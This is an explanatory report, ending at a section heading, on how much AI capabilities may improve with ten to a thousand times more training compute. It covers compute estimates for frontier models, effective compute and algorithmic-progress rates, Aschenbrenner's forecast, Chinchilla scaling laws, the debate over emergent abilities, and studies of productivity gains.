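# Forecasting AI capability gains from the next ten to a thousand times more training compute, and why timelines differ

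## What ten, a hundred or a thousand times more training compute means

Training compute is the total arithmetic that chips carry out to produce one AI model. For the leading language models, it has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that keeps public databases on AI training. The models became far more capable over the same years, in large part because training runs grew. Forecasters therefore ask how much more capable models would become with ten, a hundred or a thousand times more compute.

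Forecasters who agree on how fast training compute is growing can still disagree about when powerful AI will arrive, because they differ on how much compute it needs. Fivefold growth a year is about 0.7 orders of magnitude (OOMs, or factors of ten). If that trend holds, a forecaster who thinks three more OOMs would suffice for transformative AI (AI that changes the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did) expects it in a little over four years. Another who thinks it needs eight expects to wait more than eleven years, and probably much longer, because training costs are growing 3.5-fold a year and no company can keep that up for long. In 2023, three forecasters who debated the question gave medians of 4, 13 and 40 years.

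Part of the gap between timelines comes from real disagreement about how much capabilities improve with compute. The rest arises because people count different things as training compute, start from different models and have different capability milestones in mind.

### What goes into the count

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. In the usual shorthand, 2e25 FLOP means a 2 followed by 25 zeros.

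Most training compute has historically gone to pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token, or fragment of text, in an enormous collection of text. A standard rule of thumb estimates this compute at six operations per token for each of the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the estimate is 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8e25 FLOP.

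Reinforcement learning (RL) is part of post-training, which is everything developers do to a model after pretraining. Training compute covers both stages. In RL, the model attempts tasks such as mathematics or programming problems, and training adjusts it towards the attempts that scored well. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that pretraining used about 100 times as much compute as post-training for most language models until around September 2024, when "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering, made it worthwhile to use much more compute for post-training.

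The training total excludes inference compute, which is used to run the finished model for its users. The two overlap a little, though, because a model in RL has to generate attempts before they can be scored, so much of RL consists of running the model. A developer may also have a large model write training data for a smaller one, and Epoch AI leaves open whether the compute used to train the large model should then count towards the smaller one's total. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts DeepSeek-V3 and its variant DeepSeek-R1 as one model, since the Chinese developer DeepSeek made R1 by post-training V3.

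People most often confuse the compute for one training run with the compute for a company's whole research effort. Forecasters' figures for a model nearly always cover only the final run, which produced the released model. The research effort also includes smaller-scale experiments, generating data and training models that are never released. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares the two at three companies. At OpenAI in 2024, final runs accounted for 9.6% of roughly $5 billion in research compute spending. The shares were 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese developers whose stock-market filings disclosed their research compute spending. These estimates are very uncertain, and MiniMax's share drops to about 12% if one family of video models is excluded. They are also shares of spending rather than FLOP.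 Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so the final runs' share of FLOP is probably somewhat higher.

The size of a company's largest training run can change independently of its total compute. A company that uses a tenth of its research compute on final runs could make its largest run several times bigger without buying more chips, by sharply cutting the compute it uses for experiments. The opposite happened at OpenAI in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, while the company's spending on research compute was projected to grow from about $5 billion to about $9 billion.

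### The estimates so far

Developers rarely publish how much compute they used to train a model, so nearly all the figures in the table below are outside estimates. Epoch AI labels its confidence in each figure in its list of models trained with more than 1e25 FLOP. For GPT-2, the table uses the most common estimate. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* implies a slightly lower one, because it equates a run of 1e27 FLOP with a million repeats of GPT-2's training.

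| Model | Released | Training compute, FLOP | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | about 2e21 | commonly quoted; Transformer's comparison implies 1e21 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1e25 | Epoch AI, low precision |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 3.4e25 | Epoch AI, low precision |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | 6.4e25 | Epoch AI, low precision |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2025 | 1.5e26 | Epoch AI, speculative |
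| Grok 3 | 2025 | 4.6e26 | Epoch AI, high precision |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | about 5e26 | Epoch AI, from statements by its developer, xAI |
| Largest closed models | 2026 | about 1e27 | forum commenters |

One way to estimate training compute is to multiply the number of chips by their top speed, the length of the run and the fraction of top speed they achieve. According to leaked data cited by Transformer, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 manages at most about 3.1e14 operations a second in the usual number format, so the run would have used about 6.4e25 FLOP if every chip had worked at top speed throughout. The accepted figure of 2.1e25 FLOP would mean the chips averaged about a third of their top speed, which is plausible.

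The same calculation fits Grok 4 less well. Epoch AI estimates that its training took 246 million hours on H100s, the next generation of Nvidia chip, which have a top speed near 1e15 operations a second. At top speed throughout, they would have done just under 9e26 FLOP, so a total of 5e26 means the chips averaged about 57% of top speed. If they averaged one third, as GPT-4's did, the total would be nearer 3e26. A faster, less precise number format could explain the difference. Epoch AI warns that its Grok 4 estimates rest largely on public statements from xAI that are often vague.

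The table's compute figure for GPT-4.5 has a similar problem. Epoch AI uses about $200 million as an illustrative pretraining cost for GPT-4.5 and gives $490 million for Grok 4. At Grok 4's price per operation, $200 million buys about 2e26 FLOP, three times the number in the table. That difference is about half an order of magnitude, which is tolerable when forecasting the effect of a thousandfold increase but large when forecasting that of a tenfold one.

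When a developer reveals too little even for this kind of calculation, Epoch AI estimates compute from test scores. For each test, it fits a curve of score against compute using models whose compute is known, then reads off the compute that would match the score of the model in question. When Epoch AI tried the method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, the method gave 4.6e24, while the actual figure was 1.0e24. The estimates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro are of this type. They are usable as rough sizes, but not as evidence of how scores rise with compute, because they were derived from the scores.

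The table is weakest at the top because neither the developers nor Epoch AI seem to have published a training-compute figure for any of 2026's closed frontier models, meaning those whose parameters the developer does not release. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and methods of Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July, as undisclosed, so outsiders lack the inputs for the six-operations rule. Since September, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) has offered estimates of how much computing capacity each of five leading developers uses, but these combine research, training and inference and do not give a separate figure for any single run.

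The remaining estimates are guesses by forum commenters, who put the largest 2026 models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos, at around 1e27 FLOP. One such guess assumes 200,000 H100s, or the equivalent in Amazon's chips, running for three months at 40% of top speed in a low-precision format, which gives 1.3e27. This calculation shows only what a company with that much hardware could have done. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer in 2025 that he did not expect a pretraining run of 1e27 until 2027, and an earlier rumour that xAI had already reached that size looked dubious next to estimates closer to 1e26. The commenters' figure could easily be two or three times too high or too low.

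### Ten times more than what?

"The next three OOMs" sounds like a quantity, but it only becomes one when somebody says where the counting starts.

| Counting from | 10 times | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2e25 FLOP) | 2e26 | 2e27 | 2e28 |
| Grok 4 (5e26 FLOP) | 5e27 | 5e28 | 5e29 |
| The guess for 2026 (1e27 FLOP) | 1e28 | 1e29 | 1e30 |

The bottom right figure is 50 times the top right one. On the fivefold trend that is almost two and a half years of growth, so two forecasters who both say "three more OOMs" can differ by that much just because they count from different starting points. This matters especially for older arguments, because people who argued about the next few OOMs in 2023 were usually counting from GPT-4. Grok 4 was 1.4 OOMs beyond GPT-4. If the forum guess is right, the largest runs are now about 1.7 OOMs beyond it, which is more than half of the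 three OOMs in a thousandfold increase.

It also matters whether the baseline is the largest model or the best one. Epoch AI points out that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute, even though the record for the largest run kept climbing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 3.4e25 FLOP, used only slightly more than GPT-4. A tenfold increase in compute therefore doesn't explain why most of the best models of early 2025 were better than GPT-4.

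For a while, people used the names of OpenAI's models as units of training compute. Each whole-numbered GPT took roughly 100 times (two OOMs) more compute than the one before, with GPT-3 at around 1e23 FLOP and GPT-4 at around 1e25, so a "GPT-5-sized" run meant 1e27 or a little more. But the GPT-5 that OpenAI released in August 2025 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5, because the company had concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Epoch AI still found dramatic improvements in test scores from GPT-4 to GPT-5, as it had from GPT-3 to GPT-4. It predicted that GPT-6 would use more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but without a published compute figure, nobody outside the company can check that prediction. "GPT-6 scale" in older forecasts is best understood as about 2e29 FLOP, not as the compute used for the product that now has the name.

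Some writers measure effective compute, which includes the efficiency gains from newer algorithms as well as raw compute. From GPT-2 to GPT-4, raw compute grew by a factor of roughly 10,000. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the growth in effective compute at 100,000 to a million times, or closer to ten million once improvements after pretraining are included. The two models are therefore about four OOMs apart in raw compute, five to six in effective compute, and seven with the later improvements. A claim that the next three OOMs will bring little is much bolder if it refers to raw compute than if it refers to effective compute.

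### What the forecasts are forecasts of

Forecasts also differ in the outcome they predict. "Transformative AI" is too vague to put a date on, so forecasters substitute something they could in principle observe, and these substitutes vary a good deal in difficulty.

One common milestone is AI that can do 99% of remote jobs, meaning jobs that a person can do entirely through a computer. These include accounting, editing and project management as well as programming, and the 99% threshold allows very few exceptions. The milestone is about what AI is able to do, so it would come before AI is actually doing 99% of remote jobs, because employers might take years to adopt capable systems.

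The automated coder is a narrower target. It is an AI system that could replace all the programmers at a leading AI company. Forecasters who care about AI speeding up its own development tend to watch for it. It should come sooner than the remote-jobs standard because it covers only one occupation, and a computer can check much of that occupation's work automatically.

"General AI", or AGI, has several definitions. For the forecasting platform Metaculus's question on the first general AI system, a system must pass a range of cognitive and robotics tests. In one, it must "reliably pass a 2-hour, adversarial Turing test", a conversation in which judges try to tell it from a human and which can include text, images and audio files. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses a definition by Morris and colleagues, which requires performance at or above the 90th percentile of skilled adults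 over a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. A system with no body could meet that definition but would fail the Metaculus robotics requirement, and a larger language model may not help much with robotics.

The amounts of training compute needed to reach these targets could plausibly differ by several orders of magnitude. Someone who forecasts the automated coder for 2030 and someone who forecasts general AI in the Metaculus sense for 2040 could agree on what the next thousandfold increase in training compute will make possible.

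## Effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra compute

Developers keep finding better algorithms and better training data, so the same amount of training compute produces a more capable model each year. Effective compute takes this into account by multiplying two numbers:

effective compute = A × C

Effective compute is A × C. C is training compute in FLOP, and A is algorithmic efficiency, meaning how many times as much compute a developer would have needed to match the model with the methods of an earlier reference date. Suppose a company trains a model with 1e26 FLOP, using methods three times as efficient as the previous year's. Measured against the previous year, A is 3 and effective compute is 3e26 FLOP, which is what a developer would have needed to build an equally good model with the older methods. Because A and C multiply, growth in effective compute, measured in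 orders of magnitude (OOMs), is the sum of the OOMs of growth in each.

Nobody can observe A directly, because companies don't train huge models with outdated methods for comparison. Researchers instead fix a level of capability and track how much compute developers need to reach it. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) describes two ways to do this. In the simpler one, a researcher chooses a test score, finds the models that reached it with the least compute at each date, and draws a line through them. If the line falls from 1e25 to 1e24 FLOP in two years, A has grown tenfold, or about 3.2x a year.

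The other way is to fit an equation to many models at once. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used this one:

capability = k × log(C) + b

Capability here is a single score combined from 38 benchmarks, using the same approach as the Epoch Capabilities Index. The number k is how much the score rises with compute, and b covers everything else that makes a model better. The estimate of k, which averaged 0.168, comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models. Models within a generation share their data and algorithms, so differences in their scores should come from compute. For leading models, the estimated b rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same rise from compute alone, a developer would have to multiply C by e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, so this estimate implies that A grows about sixfold a year.

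### Aschenbrenner's count

The best-known forecast built on effective compute is *From GPT-4 to AGI* (2024), the first chapter of *Situational Awareness*, an essay series by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He added up the orders of magnitude of effective compute that led to GPT-4, then those he expected by the end of 2027.

| Source of improvement | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
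|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.5 to 4 OOMs | 2 OOMs very likely, 3 plausible |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1 to 2 OOMs | 1 to 3 OOMs, best guess 2 |
| Effective compute in total | 4.5 to 6 OOMs | 3 to 6 OOMs, best guess about 5 |
| "Unhobbling" | raw text predictor to chatbot | chatbot to agent |

The forecast extends the trends in compute and algorithms, each of which adds about half an order of magnitude a year. Aschenbrenner's best data on algorithms came from image recognition, where researchers had published their methods for a decade. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* attributes roughly 45% of the progress in that field to more compute, 45% to better algorithms and 10% to more data.

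Aschenbrenner uses "unhobbling" to mean removing limits that stop a model from using abilities it already has. For example, a model will do worse than it could on a hard mathematics problem if it must answer without working through the steps. He cites results from METR, an organisation that tests AI models on long tasks. GPT-4's base model completed 5% of the tasks and the version OpenAI released completed 20%. Better post-training, tools and supporting software later raised this to nearly 40%. He thought such gains were about as large as those from compute or algorithms, but he left them out of his effective compute total because he had no good way to convert them into orders of magnitude.

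Aschenbrenner compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student. He argued that another five OOMs should bring another jump of that size, to models that outperform people with PhDs. With unhobbling, these models would be able to do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027. The arithmetic gives only the number of OOMs. The forecast also assumes that five more would improve models as much as the last five did. Aschenbrenner called the extrapolation rough and qualitative. He also saw "a very real chance things stall out" because developers were running out of internet text to train on.

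With about 15 months of the forecast left, compute is close to his trend. Growth of half an OOM a year since GPT-4's release would total about 1.8 OOMs by now, and the largest 2026 models are at 1.7 if the forum guesses are right. Two OOMs by the end of 2027 look likely. Three would require a training run of 2e28 FLOP, about 20 times the guess for today's largest, but at the trend of fivefold growth a year, compute would grow only seven or eight times by then.

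Algorithmic progress is harder to check. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, multiplies yearly gains of 1.5x from better chips, 2.5x from higher spending and 3x from algorithms. It rounds the result down to 10x a year, which it calls conservative. This matches Aschenbrenner's figure of one OOM a year, but the agreement is weak confirmation because both estimates rely on much the same studies of algorithmic progress. If algorithms have improved 3x a year, effective compute is now a little over three OOMs beyond GPT-4 and would be a little short of five by the end of 2027.

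The forecast about agents has held up well. In 2024, Aschenbrenner complained that models mostly couldn't think before answering, use a computer or work on a project unattended. Genewein and colleagues now list AI systems that translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks and produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in one batch. Aschenbrenner also expected models to master GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, within a generation or two. By early 2025 the best models were outscoring PhD-level experts on it, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. His main claim, that AI could do an AI researcher's whole job by 2027, is still open, and Genewein and colleagues write that the automation of AI research "has only just begun".

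### How fast algorithms are improving

The usual figure of 3x a year comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues analysed more than 200 test results from language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months. They looked only at pretraining, and their data end before reasoning models appeared.

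Later estimates differ a lot. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, fitted trend lines to the most compute-efficient models of 2023 to 2025 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested individual innovations on small models and extrapolated to larger ones.

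| Estimate | What it covers | Growth of A per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | mainly model design, 2012–2023 | 2.1x | none given |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | pretraining, 2012–2023 | about 3x | 1.8x to 5.3x; 1.5x to 64x on updated data |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | leading models with known compute, some post-training | about 6x | 1x to 50x |
| Epoch AI | all training, the author's best guess | about 10x | 2x to 50x |
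| Scher | catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025 | 16x or about 60x | 2x to 200x around his own forecast of 20x |

Scher's figures are so high partly because he measured catch-up progress, which is how quickly other developers become able to match a capability with little compute once somebody has reached it. Unlike the leader, followers know the goal is achievable, and they can train on text written by the leading model, whose own training compute doesn't count towards theirs. Catch-up progress matters for how fast dangerous capabilities spread, but effective compute at the frontier concerns how much further the best model will go, which Scher is clear he did not measure.

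His two figures also come from the same data. He calculated a rate for each of about a dozen capability levels, and the rates ranged from 2x to 30,000x a year. The median is 16x, while an average weighted by his confidence in each level is 57x, which he rounds to 60x.

Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and co-author of the Rosetta Stone paper, thought that two inefficient models, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, had inflated the results. If a developer makes up for weak algorithms with huge amounts of compute, the next model to match its score will look like a breakthrough. When Scher removed both models, the weighted figure fell only to 44x and the median stayed at 16x. Shah withdrew the claim, but he still thought the method overstated progress, because developers increasingly train models to do well on the tests and because reasoning models move some of the compute from training to inference.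 He agreed, though, that 3x was too low for catch-up. He forecast that the compute needed to match one DeepSeek model would fall about 13-fold in the year to September 2026, not far from Scher's 20x.

Estimates for the frontier are uncertain for a different reason. They depend heavily on the value of k in the equation that Ho, Denain and colleagues used. When k is small, compute adds little to capability, so most of the gains must have come from algorithms. Llama 2 gives a k of 0.20 and growth in A of about 4x a year, while Llama 3.1 gives 0.12 and about 20x. Each generation supplied just four models, and choosing one generation over the other changes the estimated growth in A fivefold.

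Progress is also hard to measure because companies differ in the quality of their algorithms and data at any one time. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, did about as well and used around a fifth of the compute. If that gap reflected a month of progress in the whole field, A would be growing by a factor of 244 million a year. Statistical methods avoid such extreme estimates but can still count differences between companies as progress over time. Epoch AI cites an analysis by the economist Parker Whitfill in which this error could make the estimated growth rate as much as nine times the true rate.

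For forecasting frontier models, the most defensible central guess for algorithmic progress is 3x to 6x a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) notes that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed about 4x in 2025. There is reason to guess higher if all of post-training is included, but very little data to go on. Anthropic's separate figure of 3x a year for post-training is an informal estimate without published reasoning. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses it to reach a total of more than 30x a year.

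### What three OOMs can mean

The choice of growth rate makes a large difference over several years. If training compute grows 4x a year, its average over the past decade according to Genewein and colleagues, each year adds 0.602 orders of magnitude. A thousandfold increase is three orders of magnitude, so it takes 3 ÷ 0.602, or about five years, during which algorithms also improve.

| Algorithms improve by | Gain in A | Gain in effective compute |
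|---|---|---|
| 1.5x a year | 0.9 OOMs | 3.9 OOMs, or about 7,500 times |
| 3x a year | 2.4 OOMs | 5.4 OOMs, or about 240,000 times |
| 6x a year | 3.9 OOMs | 6.9 OOMs, or about 7.5 million times |

If algorithms improve 3x a year, effective compute will grow about as much during the next thousandfold increase in physical compute as it did from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which was five to six orders of magnitude. At 1.5x a year, it would grow by at least one order of magnitude less, and at 6x by roughly one more. The 1.5x rate reflects the view that most efficiency gains fade when developers scale them up over several orders of magnitude.

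"Three OOMs" could mean a thousand times more physical compute or a thousand times more effective compute. If physical compute grows 4x a year and algorithms improve 3x a year, effective compute grows 12x a year and reaches three OOMs in 2.8 years, when physical compute has grown less than 50 times. So if two forecasters say that three OOMs will change little, one may mean effective compute and be predicting less than three years ahead, while the other means physical compute and is predicting five years ahead, when effective compute would be more than a hundred times higher.

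### When A and C don't simply multiply

Multiplying A by C assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in a large run as in a small one. Gundlach and colleagues found that this was not true of the most important improvement, the transformer, which is the design behind nearly all current language models. They compared it with the previous standard, the LSTM, using tiny models of at most 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one.

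Switching from LSTMs to early transformers reduces the compute needed by a factor of 352 when extrapolated to 1.3e22 FLOP, a typical training run for notable models in 2023. In 2022, developers learned that they had been making models too large and training them on too little data. Correcting this saves another factor of 3.7, and that saving also grows with scale. The other innovations counted save a combined factor of only 2.6. The total is about 3,360, and 88% of it, counted in OOMs, comes from the two innovations that depend on scale. Much of what looked like a steady stream of inventions may have come from these two becoming more valuable as training runs grew.

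This makes A depend on what you compare with. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger modern transformers, all built the same way. The models' efficiency grows 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but it is always twice that of a plain transformer, so A doesn't grow at all in the second comparison. OOMs from one comparison therefore can't be added to OOMs from the other.

These results are quite uncertain. The LSTM runs used less than 1e17 FLOP, so the estimate for 2023 extrapolates across about five orders of magnitude, and a small error in the slope would cause a large error in the estimate. Few researchers have worked out how best to scale LSTMs, which may make them look worse than they are. The experiments also didn't cover training data or post-training.

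Even if the result is right, a forecaster who expects compute and A to keep growing together as they have can reasonably use the historical rate for A. Compute grew throughout the period in which researchers measured A, so that rate already includes the gains that came from scale. The rate would be too high for a forecast in which compute stops growing. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), which uses an earlier version of the figures, calculates that efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months rather than every 7 if training runs had stayed at 1e18 FLOP.

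Some gains shrink with scale. Forethought cites research in which filtering out low-quality text helped small training runs but hurt large ones. Gains also overlap. When Gundlach and colleagues combined a set of improvements, they got a 7.9-fold saving, but multiplying the savings measured one at a time gave 21.7. A forecaster who multiplies the results of separate papers will therefore tend to overestimate A.

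Compute and algorithms are also complements, meaning that more of one makes the other more useful. RL works only if the model sometimes succeeds, since there is otherwise nothing to reinforce. Epoch AI thinks that training GPT-2 to reason would probably have been a waste of time, however good the algorithm. The formula doesn't capture this, because it treats a tenfold gain in efficiency as equal to ten times the compute at any size. Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's output, also fits the formula poorly. In one early example, the small model kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of the training compute. That looks like a roughly 30-fold gain in A, but it doesn't make the largest model any better.

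Complementarity could also speed up progress. Forethought points out that larger training runs could make some algorithms useful that nobody can benefit from or even notice today. Future progress could therefore be faster or slower than past rates suggest.

Much of A may come from better data rather than better algorithms. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so growth of 10x a year would make the later model about a million times more efficient. Their designs don't differ nearly enough to explain that. Epoch AI thinks better data account for much of the gap, since developers now filter their text heavily, pay specialists to write examples and use models to generate more. This would also help explain why models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute. But Ho, Denain and colleagues still got 6x after leaving out distilled models, and Gundlach and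 colleagues note that most older web datasets are within a factor of three of one another in efficiency.

For a forecast of the frontier, it doesn't much matter whether a compute saving came from data or from code, as long as such savings continue. The source matters more for how much different tasks benefit. Developers choose data to improve the skills they can measure, so a large gain in A on mathematics tests may bring only a small gain on work that no test covers. Epoch AI's author thinks this should make people only slightly more sceptical of the fast estimates, because models carry over some of what they learn to other tasks.

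Developers also need compute to find better algorithms. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale", so companies have to test them in sizeable experiments. Most research compute already goes to work other than final runs. If research compute grew more slowly, both A and C would probably slow, and a forecaster who extended the two trends separately would miss the connection. More efficient algorithms partly offset this effect because experiments then need less compute. A later section discusses how strong the link is. Aschenbrenner partly accounted for it. He expected about ten OOMs of effective compute over this decade and much slower growth afterwards, with algorithmic progress slowing as growth in spending and the supply of researchers slowed.

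## How much test scores have risen with each tenfold increase in compute

The most predictable effect of more training compute is lower prediction error, which researchers call loss. In pretraining, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A model that was always certain and right would have a loss of zero. Test scores matter more to forecasters, but they change much less predictably with compute.

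### Scaling laws

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained language models of many sizes at OpenAI. They found that loss fell as a power law in compute, meaning that each tenfold increase in compute multiplied the loss by the same factor. The exponent was about −0.05, so ten times more compute lowered the loss by about 11%.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) refined this at DeepMind in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, for which they trained more than 400 models. Most people call it the Chinchilla paper, after the model it introduced. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, still treat it as the basic model of how pretraining loss depends on data and compute. The formula is:

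loss = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the error that would remain however large the model became, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will write next. The other two terms are the reducible error, one from the model being too small and the other from it being trained on too little text.

Suppose the compute for a run the size of Llama 3.1-405B increases tenfold three times. Compute is proportional to N × D, so each step multiplies both N and D by the square root of ten, or about 3.16.

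| Training compute, FLOP | Parameters | Tokens | Reducible error | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8e25 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 0.129 | 1.819 |
| 3.8e26 | 1.3 trillion | 49 trillion | 0.091 | 1.781 |
| 3.8e27 | 4.1 trillion | 156 trillion | 0.065 | 1.755 |
| 3.8e28 | 13 trillion | 493 trillion | 0.046 | 1.736 |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 29% of the remaining reducible error. The third increase therefore removes only about half as much error as the first, yet requires a hundred times as much compute. Over the thousandfold increase, total loss falls by less than 5%, and the typical probability the model assigns to the correct token rises from 16.2% to 17.6%.

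These figures are predictions for the kind of text that DeepMind used, so they aren't Llama's real losses. They also extrapolate a long way, since the last row has about 65,000 times Chinchilla's compute. The formula's constants are uncertain too. *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* (2024), by Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI, refitted the formula and got different values, with which each OOM removes about 34% of the reducible error. Both versions predict steady proportional gains with no sudden stop.

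### Why lower error doesn't tell you which abilities appear

A forecaster cannot use the formula to work out what a model with a loss of 1.74 can do that a model with a loss of 1.82 cannot, because loss is an average over all tokens. Most tokens are fairly easy to predict, and only a few depend on getting a calculation right or noticing a flaw in an argument. The same fall in loss could come from slightly better predictions everywhere or from a large improvement in a few difficult passages.

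Before it trained GPT-4, OpenAI had some success in predicting the model's loss and how often it would solve a set of programming problems, based on models trained with no more than a thousandth of the compute. But the company reported that some abilities remained hard to predict. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* describes how OpenAI's coding models solved steadily harder problems as compute grew 100,000-fold.

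*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known evidence that gains can be unpredictable. It lists tasks on which models did no better than chance over a wide range of sizes, then suddenly did much better. On a set of arithmetic problems, for example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2e22 FLOP. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, several families of models scored about as well as guessing at around 1e22 FLOP and well above chance by 3e23 to 5e23. If abilities do arrive this suddenly, a smooth trend in loss could hide a large jump in what the next model can do.

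Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that sudden jumps in test scores mostly come from how researchers score the tests. If an answer has ten tokens and gets credit only when all ten are right, a model that gets each token right 50% of the time will succeed on 0.1% of problems. At 70% per token it will succeed on 3%, and at 90% on 35%. Accuracy per token rises by the same amount at each step, but the test score barely changes at first and then jumps.

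"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on a large set of tasks appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a nearly correct answer. Rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of wrong characters showed smooth improvement with model size. The paper also produced apparent emergence in image-recognition models, where nobody had reported it, by choosing a harsh scoring rule.

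That explains a lot of the evidence, but probably not all of it. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) followed models of different sizes through training. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until loss fell below a threshold, even with scoring rules that give partial credit. The threshold was about the same for models of different sizes.

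The scoring explanation implies that forecasters can often use a smoother measure to anticipate an ability that test scores don't yet show. But many real tasks also give little or no credit for work that is almost right. A program with one wrong character may not run, and a proof with one false step is invalid. An ability can therefore improve steadily on a smoother measure and still become useful suddenly.

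A further problem with multiple-choice tests is that how well compute predicts a score depends on the metric, as Schaeffer and colleagues found in a later paper that Ho and colleagues cite. To predict whether a model will choose the right option, you need to know the probabilities it assigns to the wrong options as well as the right one, and the probabilities of the wrong options don't follow compute as reliably.

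### Gains on tests and at work

Average scores over many tasks are more predictable than scores on individual tasks. In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), David Owen of Epoch AI used models from eleven families whose training compute spanned five orders of magnitude. He fitted curves to the smaller models' scores and checked them against models with ten times more compute. For the average score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks, the predictions were off by 6 percentage points on average, compared with 18 points for individual tasks.

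Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, found that accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rises by about 12 percentage points with each tenfold increase in compute. On the hardest level of MATH, a collection of competition problems, the gain is about 17 points, though the data are much noisier. The GPQA gain begins only at about 1e24 FLOP. Most models trained with less compute did no better than guessing, and some did worse because they could not handle the question format.

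These slopes don't hold for the best models. The GPQA trend starts at 1e24 FLOP with a score of 25%, the same as guessing. At 12 points per OOM, a model would need nearly four more OOMs, or about 6e27 FLOP, to score 70%. That is several times more than the forum guesses for the largest runs of 2026, but OpenAI's o1 scored 70% in 2024. Denain couldn't include o1 in the analysis because nobody had a compute estimate for it. He also noted that newer models generally beat older ones trained with the same compute.

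Some experiments have measured the effect on people's work instead. For *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), the Yale economist Ali Merali gave 300 professional translators 1,800 tasks. They worked either without AI or with one of 13 language models that differed in training compute. For each tenfold increase in the model's training compute, the translators finished tasks 12.3% faster and their grades rose by 0.18 standard deviations. Less skilled translators gained about four times as much speed as more skilled ones.

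If the speed effect stayed the same over three more tenfold increases in compute, translators would finish in about two-thirds of the time they take now, which is useful but far from replacing them. The experiment could not have detected full replacement because a person did every task. The models with more compute also tended to have better training methods, so compute alone probably accounts for less than the 12.3% reduction in time per tenfold increase.

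Merali's later experiment tried to separate the effect of compute from that of better algorithms. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did professional tasks with one of 13 models. Each year of model progress reduced the time they took by 8%, and he attributed 56% of the gain to compute and 44% to algorithms. The gains were smaller on tasks that required the AI to use tools and carry out several steps than on analysis, so it is risky to apply the translation result to agents, which many short timelines depend on.

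### How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines tests

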